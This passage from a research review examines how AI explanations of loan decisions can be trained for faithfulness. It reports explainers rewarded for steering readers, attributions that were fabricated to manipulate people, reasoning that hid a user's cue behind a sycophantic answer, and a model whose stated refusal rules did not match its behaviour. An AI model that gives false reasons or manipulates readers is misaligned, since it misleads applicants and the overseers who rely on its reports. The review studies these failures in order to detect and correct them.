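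Another group of readers could have seen only the verdict that HD-RL's hints implied, "AI" or "human". If this group had done as well as the readers with hints, the hints would mostly have been passing on the model's opinion. If the readers with hints had done better, and especially if they had more often rejected the model's opinion when it was wrong, the hints would have helped them judge for themselves. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses a similar standard, comparing what people achieve with an explanation to what they achieve with the AI's prediction alone.

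Showing readers a plain verdict might even have worked better than HD-RL. The version of Qwen trained on its own verdicts judged 85.7% of its test posts correctly, but readers who saw its hints, which left out the verdict, were right only 54.6% of the time. If they had seen the verdict, they could have matched HD-RL's 63.7% by following it on 38% of posts and guessing on the rest.

The test also had no group that read the post without hints. The volunteers' 51.3% came from people who had hints, possibly bad ones, so nobody can tell how much of HD-RL's advantage is an improvement over reading the post alone.

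Experiments that include a verdict-only condition have had mixed results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which raised only their confidence.

Logic questions from the US law school admission test gave the opposite result. The AI was right on six questions out of ten. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, and people who also read a language model's explanations scored 72.5%, better than the AI. Those who read the explanations corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the answers.

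A likely reason is that a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument, while the rule behind a visual puzzle is hard to put into words. An officer can likewise check parts of an explanation against the applicant's file, such as whether the debts are as high as stated, but the file does not show whether those debts lowered the score.

HD-RL would not help with that, because its reward doesn't measure faithfulness. The hints don't have to name the features that led the explainer to flag a possible AI. If a lender copied the method, its explainer could learn to mention whatever makes officers decide correctly, whether or not it is true.

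The lender would also struggle to calculate the reward. Shu and colleagues knew who had written every post, but a lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It could instead plant errors in old files and reward explanations that help officers find them. For explanations written for applicants, it could ask applicants which changes would lead to an approval and check their answers against the decision model.

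### Help and manipulation

A model that predicts how readers respond to an explanation can also serve to steer them. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tried this with attributions instead of text. People judged incomes, the risk that a defendant would reoffend, and whether texts were biased or toxic. They saw an AI's recommendation together with a score for each feature or word. From earlier participants' decisions, the researchers trained a model *H* of how people respond, and then searched for scores *e′* that would lead a reader to a chosen decision *t*:

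$$\min_{e'} \; L\bigl(H(x, y, e'),\, t\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{sign}\Bigl(\sum_i e'_i\Bigr) = y$$

Here *x* is the case, *y* is the AI's recommendation (1 or −1), and *L* measures how far the predicted response is from the target. The condition requires only that the scores add up in favour of the recommendation. The search started from random numbers and did not use the decision model, so this condition was the only link between the scores and how the model worked.

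The researchers first chose targets that were unfair, such as judging men's incomes high and women's low. People's decisions became less fair on at least one measure in three of the four tasks, with a weaker sign of the same effect in the fourth. The researchers then chose targets that combined human and AI judgements to be as accurate as possible, and people's accuracy rose in three of the four tasks. People did not rate the invented scores as significantly less transparent or useful than real ones from SHAP or LIME with either kind of target.

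A lender could do this by swapping two figures in the refused applicant's table, so that income gets −0.25 and the debt ratio gets +0.05. The contributions would still add up to a score of 0.30. If the letter then blamed low income, a program that checked it against the altered table would find no error.

So better decisions are not enough to show that an explanation helped. The people whose accuracy rose had been given false reasons, and an officer in their position might repeat those reasons to an applicant. Shu and colleagues criticise Li and Yin's approach for steering people towards a target without making the facts clearer. HD-RL aims for the right answer, which is a more honest target, but it would also reward steering.

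Sticking to true reasons does not rule out manipulation either. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three company shares, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The AI matched its style to some participants' personalities and fitted its arguments to some participants' circumstances and values. The evidence and the kind of recommendation stayed the same throughout.

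More people changed their ranking when the arguments were tailored to their circumstances (59.2%, up from 35.0%), and rankings moved closer to the AI's. Tailoring the arguments to personality had no reliable effect. People noticed that the arguments were personal and said the AI had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as more correct or trustworthy. Satisfaction surveys would therefore not have detected the effect, and telling people about the tailoring may not be enough to protect them.

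The researchers had assigned the AI's ranking in advance, without regard to what suited the person. If they had assigned the opposite ranking, the AI would have used the same person's age and values to argue for it. Personal details that can support any conclusion do not help someone choose one. A lender's letter would have the same fault if it cited an applicant's young family to make a refusal sound sensible, when the decision model had not used that information.

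A more defensible approach is for the lender to settle the reasons before tailoring the explanation, then vary only the wording, detail and advice. The lender should also check how the tailoring affects decisions. If it helps loan officers, they should overturn more mistaken refusals without overturning more sound ones. The tailoring is serving the lender rather than the reader if officers simply agree with the model more often, or if applicants with good grounds for an appeal stop appealing.

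## Can a model be trained to explain itself faithfully?

Training an explainer on readers' decisions rewards any text that leads them to the right answer, even if the reasons it gives are false. To reward true reasons, researchers instead check the explanation against the decision model. They can't observe the model's reasons directly, but they can run it on changed inputs and see whether the output changes. They therefore use simulatability, previously a test, as the training target, and reward an explanation when it lets an observer, usually another language model, predict the outputs on changed inputs.

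### One round on the loan case

Suppose an explainer writes three letters to the refused applicant. One gives high debts as the main reason, another gives low income, and the last states only that the application fell below the lender's standards. A program then runs the decision model on two changed versions of the application. The model still refuses the application with double the income, but approves the one with most of the debts paid off. The observer reads each letter and predicts the two decisions without seeing them.

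| Reason in the letter | Prediction with double the income | Prediction with most debts paid off | Reward | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debts | Refusal (right) | Approval (right) | 1 | +1.22 |
| Low income | Approval (wrong) | Refusal (wrong) | 0 | −1.22 |
| Below our standards | Refusal (right) | Refusal (wrong) | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column uses GRPO's formula, with a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.41. Training makes the letter about debts more likely and the letter about income less likely, although nobody told the program which reason was true.

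The lender needs some changes that reverse the decision and some that don't. If the program had changed only the income, the vague letter would have earned as much as the letter about debts, and the explainer could have learned to be vague. The lender should also compare the observer's predictions with and without each letter. An observer who knew only that the lender had refused the application would probably predict two more refusals and get one right, so the vague letter doesn't improve the predictions.

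The reward also depends on the observer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had a weaker and a stronger language model predict how other models would answer changed versions of yes-or-no questions. Explanations from the untrained models raised the weaker observer's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, because the stronger one could already predict many of the answers. Explanations helped human observers too. But the gain varied with how the researchers changed the questions, so a single figure for how much an explanation helps can be misleading.

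### Training a model to mention what changed its answer

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) applied this reward to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In their main experiments, they took questions with two possible answers and added cues, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. The changed input was the same question without the cue. In lending, the cue might be a branch manager's note recommending refusal.

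Each round of training works as follows:

1. The model answers the question with the cue and without it.
2. Another language model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the model's reasoning and its answer. It then predicts the answer without the cue.
3. If the simulator is wrong, the model rewrites its own reasoning to state openly that the cue influenced it. It gets up to ten attempts to write something from which the simulator predicts correctly.
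4. Training makes the model more likely to produce the reasoning that passed and less likely to produce the reasoning that failed.

For a question *x*, the loss is

$$L = -R\,\log p(r^{+}, y^{+} \mid x) \;-\; \lambda R\,\log\bigl(1 - p(r^{-}, y^{-} \mid x) + \epsilon\bigr)$$

where *r* is the reasoning, *y* is the answer, and the plus and minus signs mark the good and bad examples. The first term shrinks as the good example becomes more likely, and the second shrinks as the bad one becomes less likely. λ is 0.4, so the good examples count for more, and ε is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite. The weight *R* depends on a comparison with a simulator that sees the answer but not the reasoning. Reasoning is "actively helpful" if only the simulator that reads it predicts correctly, and "actively harmful" if only that simulator goes wrong.

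Hase and Potts measured success with

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1 - \text{FPR})}$$

Here TPR is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator identifies, and FPR is the share of other answers that it wrongly attributes to the cue. A model cannot score well by always or never mentioning cues.

The headline gain was 35 points, and gains ranged from 31 to 48 points across four sets of questions. On a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator identified 12% of the cue-driven answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement also extended to kinds of cue not used in training.

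In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to have eaten their husband's donut and said they thought it wasn't. Before training, the model answered no without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it still answered no, but wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it was going along with the user's view when it would normally answer yes. The method makes the explanation more honest without improving the decision, although a lender that reads such an explanation at least knows what to fix.

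Hase and Potts also tried prompting a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. They asked it for exhaustive reasoning, gave it the definition of faithfulness, and described the test it would have to pass. Describing the test was effective, but training beat the best prompt by 25 points. This is a clearer advantage for fine-tuning than in the comparisons of general quality, where a strong prompted model often did as well. Larger models also gained more from training. Qwen models with 4 billion and 235 billion weights both started at 35% on new cues, and training raised them to 61% and 70%.

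Rewriting made the training faster. An OpenAI model with 120 billion weights reached a score of 78% in two hours with rewriting. Reinforcement learning alone, which can only reward faithful reasoning that the model happens to produce, took more than ten hours to reach the same score. Reinforcement learning alone also lengthened the average piece of reasoning from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left the length almost unchanged.

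### Where the gains shrink

The gain fell to about 2 points when Hase and Potts replaced planted cues with more general changes, such as asking the same question about a different mineral or swapping "most" for "least". Even that figure overstates the effect on explanations, because the simulator given only the answers also improved on two of the four sets of questions. On those sets, the model's answers had become easier to predict, but its reasoning had become no more informative. Training on cues also did not carry over to general changes, or vice versa.

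A planted cue is an easy case because everybody knows in advance what the explanation should mention. The model could rewrite nearly all of its failed explanations when there was a cue, but only 70% to 80% for general changes. Loan decisions probably fall between the two. The lender knows every field in the file and can change each one, but several fields may matter at once, and their effects may depend on one another.

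Training also did little for cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. The score for these rose only from 53% to 57%, while the score for cues in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%. Each question had just two options, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, but Hase and Potts suspect that language models handle negation badly. This matters to lenders because the reasons for refusing a loan are mostly evidence against approving it.

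The method could still help with awkward factors, such as the percentage of minority residents in an applicant's neighbourhood. A lender could change that percentage, run LEXMA again, and reward explanations that mention the neighbourhood only when the decision changes. Nobody has yet tried this on loans.

### Training on known weights

Another approach is to give a model decision rules that the researchers already know, and then train it to report them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos. Every option had five attributes, and the character preferred the option with the higher value of

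$$V(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

where *o_i* is the option's value on attribute *i*, put on a common scale, and *ω_i* is a random weight between −100 and 100. Because the weights were random, a character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and common sense was no guide.

The models trained on 50 choices by each character and never saw the weights. The researchers had the models make new choices for each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models actually used. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. Finally, they trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half.

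The table shows the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights that guided their choices. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets rose and fell together perfectly.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original models, which had not learned the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
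| Characters with no assigned weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights before the training on reports and about 55% afterwards. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found for people describing their own choices is about 0.80, which corresponds to about 64% of the variation.

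This experiment resembles lending more than most work on language models' explanations does. The characters chose between loans, among other things, and credit scorecards also use a weighted sum of attributes. A lender with a model like LEXMA could estimate the weight the model gives each attribute from several thousand decisions, then train the model to report those weights.

But a lender that has estimated the weights can print them in a table without the model. The training is useful only if it improves reports about decisions that nobody has analysed, so the last two rows matter most. In those rows, the models used whatever preferences they already had for characters they had not trained on, and the training on reports still helped.

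Those preferences were not random, however. A model can make a sensible guess at the weights Jean Valjean would use to choose a cereal, and so could a different model. Plunkett and colleagues did not compare the models' reports with an outsider's guesses, and they do not claim that the models were introspecting. They suggest that training on the choices may have taught the models to give matching reports as a side effect.

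A general weight is also not a reason for a particular decision. If a model weighs debts heavily but refuses an applicant whose debts are average, something else must explain the refusal. And a single weight cannot describe a model that penalises debts more when income is low.

### Making stated rules match behaviour

The researchers had to know the right answer to train on reports of the weights. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, instead reward a model for agreement between what it states about its behaviour and what it does. The model states a rule in one conversation and acts in another, without seeing the rule. Training can then change the rule to fit the behaviour, change the behaviour to fit the rule, or do some of each:

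$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

With λ at 0, only the explanations train, and with λ at 1, only the behaviour does.

The simpler of their two experiments used imaginary coins. A language model learned to produce sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. For half of the coins it also learned to state that chance. For 40 of the others, the researchers rewarded the model when the chance it stated fitted its own flips. If the flips contain *h* heads and *t* tails and the model states a chance *q*, the reward is

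$$\phi = h \ln q + t \ln(1-q)$$

For 70 heads and 30 tails, the reward is −61 if the stated chance of heads is 0.7, −69 if it is 0.5, and −119 if it is 0.2. The reward is highest when the stated chance matches the share of heads.

The researchers kept the last ten coins out of this training to test whether the model had learned to describe itself more generally. On those coins, R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained on the true chances for all 90 other coins reached 0.62. Ten coins is a small sample, but rewarding agreement seems to have worked about as well as supplying the right answers.

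The other experiment tested whether a model follows its own rules for refusing harmful requests. The researchers had the main model, Llama 3.1 8B, generate rules for several categories of request, and a panel of prompted judges scored whether its responses followed them. For example, when asked how it handled requests that encourage discrimination, it generated a rule against responding to requests that invoke or exemplify discriminatory stereotypes. It then complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-western thinkers.

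After the researchers trained only Llama's explanations, its stated rules predicted its behavior much better. Another language model used each rule to write requests that Llama should refuse. Llama refused 36% of them before the training and 92% afterwards. In another test, an observer predicted Llama's responses to 400 borderline requests with and without the rules. With the rules, the observer made 9% more errors before the training and 81% fewer afterwards.

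Training only Llama's behaviour cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a standard test from 15% to 0.5%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests Llama refused from 1% to 10%. The rules became less useful to the outside observer, whose errors rose by 29%. Training both together gave results in between.

A lender would face the same choice. It could train the letters to fit the decisions, which would leave the decisions unchanged, or train the decisions to fit its published criteria. The second option might be a good way to enforce a policy, but it would change who gets a loan, so the lender would have to check the new decisions for accuracy and fairness.

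Pres and colleagues found that models rewarded for agreement often drifted towards a rule such as "be safe", which is too vague to predict what a model will do. An equivalent in lending would be "We refuse applications that fall below our standards". The researchers limited the problem by making the model name what it would refuse, what it would do and under which conditions, and by using judges with conflicting ethical views, who tend to disagree about vague rules. They also needed both requests the model would refuse and requests it would accept. Their method worked less well on a Qwen model that complied with almost everything, because there were few refusals to test the rules against. Similarly, a lender that trained its explainer only on refusals would learn little about what separates them from approvals.

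### Explaining a model that keeps changing

When the same model makes decisions and explains them, training it to explain can also change its decisions. By the end of training, the examples it learned from may no longer describe how it behaves.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) examines how accurate the training examples have to be. In one experiment, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions with hints and learned to explain its answers. At every step, the researchers rewrote the training examples so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour, and randomly made the rest wrong. When at least 70% matched, the trained explanations fitted the model's new behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60% or below, they fitted neither well. So the examples don't have to be perfect, but a lender that updates its model several times should not keep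 using explanations of the first version.

The lender could also stop the decisions from changing. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty for departing from the original model on ordinary conversations. The model's behaviour stayed almost the same while it learned to answer questions about itself. The penalty did not improve those answers, but a lender may care more about stability. A similar penalty might have stopped LEXMA's tone training from changing its decisions.

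### From predicting changes to writing explanations

Hints and coins are artificial, so Karvonen and colleagues wanted to know whether training would also help models explain behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and had an AI investigator look for unexpected responses. For each unexpected response, the investigator edited the prompt in several ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

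One case involved a short program with a function that adds a minimum to a random number below a maximum. Google's Gemma 3 model misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 attempts. The mistake came from the input names, "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma misstated the range only once in 30 attempts.

The researchers trained two Qwen models on yes-or-no questions about such experiments. The model with 8 billion weights was trained on nearly 37,000 questions, and the one with 397 billion on just over 40,000. Each question described an edit and asked whether it would change the model's behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points.

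Both models became much better at answering questions about new cases, including cases from a different source of prompts. They came close to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that read the same conversations. They also improved on planted hints, which their training had not targeted. In one of those tests, people described a dispute and gave their own opinion about who was at fault. Before training, the smaller Qwen model always replied that the opinion had changed its verdict. After training, it recognised 82% of the cases in which this was true and wrongly answered yes in 9% of the others. The larger model still rarely answered yes. It recognised 11% of the cases in which the opinion had changed its verdict and never answered yes wrongly.

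This is a broader improvement than Hase and Potts achieved, but the models only answered yes or no. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone who can describe the edit and run the model can try the edit themselves. An applicant or loan officer needs an explanation that names the important factor without being asked about it.

The researchers also trained the models to write out the causes of each behaviour, using the investigator's reports as examples, with mixed results. In the test with people's opinions, the smaller model said the opinion had influenced its verdict in 84% of the cases where it had and 82% of those where it had not. It had learned to give this kind of reason, but not to recognise when it was true. The larger model did better, citing the opinion in 61% of the cases where it had mattered and 31% of those where it had not.

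The researchers then gave the explanations to five observers, ranging from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8, and asked them to predict the effects of edits. The untrained models' explanations made no difference. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest observers but misled the strongest, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Weak observers had little accuracy to lose by believing these claims, but strong observers could often have predicted better from the conversation alone.

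In lending, the loan officer is usually a stronger observer than the applicant because the officer has the file. A letter that improves the applicant's understanding could therefore still mislead the officer, and tests that use only a weak observer would not detect this.

The failure shows the limits of copying good-looking explanations, but leaves open how well a reward for simulatability would work on the same cases. The models learned by imitating the investigator's written reports, which Karvonen and colleagues say are probably wrong or incomplete in many cases. Unlike Counterfactual Simulation Training, the experiment did not reward models when their explanations helped an observer. The cases were also unusually difficult, since most involved odd mistakes in long conversations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models' explanations did help observers, but it used decisions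 about tables of data, which are closer to loan files. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in cases may explain the different results.

### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

A language model may have information about its own reasons that no outsider can get, which researchers call *privileged access*. If it does, a lender that uses a separate explainer goes without that information. Researchers test for privileged access by training two models, the one being studied and an outsider, on the same record of the first model's behaviour. If the first model has privileged access, it should predict its own behaviour better than the outsider does.

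The best-known test is in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models about simple properties of answers they would give, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. The models had to reply without working through the question in writing. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li and colleagues) asked about the effects of removing a hint from a question and of changing some of the activations inside a model. Karvonen and colleagues used yes-or-no questions about prompt edits.

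| | Model being predicted | Its own accuracy | Outsider's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues, simple properties | GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Binder and colleagues, simple properties | Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Li and colleagues, removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Li and colleagues, changing activations | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
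| Karvonen and colleagues, editing prompts | Qwen3-8B | No advantage | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Karvonen and colleagues, editing prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | No advantage | Qwen3-8B |

Later papers describe the *Looking Inward* result in opposite ways. Plunkett and colleagues cite it as evidence that models have privileged access, while Karvonen and colleagues cite it as a case where researchers found none. Both descriptions are accurate because they refer to different experiments. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues found that models had a clear advantage in predicting simple properties of their own short answers. More training examples did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. But models had no such advantage in judging whether someone's stated opinion had biased an answer, and could not detect this bias in their own answers.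 They also struggled to predict features of their longer texts, such as the name of a story's main character.

On the bias test, the one that resembles explaining a loan decision, Li and colleagues found a large advantage where Binder and colleagues had found none. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the same pair of models as Li and colleagues and found no advantage. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model may need more examples when the task is broad, because it has to learn how it generally behaves before any inside information can help.

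The kind of answer may matter too. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by silently working out its answer and then reporting on it. That would be feasible for a multiple-choice question with the hint removed, where the answer is a single letter, but much harder for the long responses to real conversations that Karvonen and colleagues mostly used. If this is right, the advantage comes from a model's ability to rerun its own decision rather than from any record of its reasons. A lender can already do the same by running the decision model on a changed application and giving the result to any explainer.

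Other researchers doubt that the advantage shows self-knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict its own behavior better than a differently trained model can because of differences between the two, without any introspection. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models were no better at judging their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their output is) than at judging other models'.

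Whether a separate explainer does worse than the decision model itself matters more to a lender than whether this counts as self-knowledge. Random forests and XGBoost models can't write, so they can't explain their own decisions. The question arises only for a language model that makes decisions, like LEXMA.

Even then, a separate explainer can keep most of the advantage. Li and colleagues left the original model unchanged and trained a copy of it to write the explanations. In another experiment, they had models describe what particular activation patterns inside Llama 3.1 8B represented. The earlier Llama 3 8B did this about as well as a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and both did better than an unrelated Qwen model of similar size. Having similar internal activations seemed to help. A lender could therefore freeze its decision model and train a copy to explain it, which would also keep the training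 from changing any decisions.

A copy may also need fewer examples. With less than 1% of the training data, the copy of Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on those descriptions, while the Qwen model reached 24% to 66% of its own final scores, which were lower. Needing fewer examples matters most when each one is hard to produce. It matters less for a loan model, because a program can easily produce examples by changing an application and running the model again.

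Li and colleagues caution that in high-stakes settings, people must always check a model's explanations of itself with more rigorous methods, such as direct experiments on the model.
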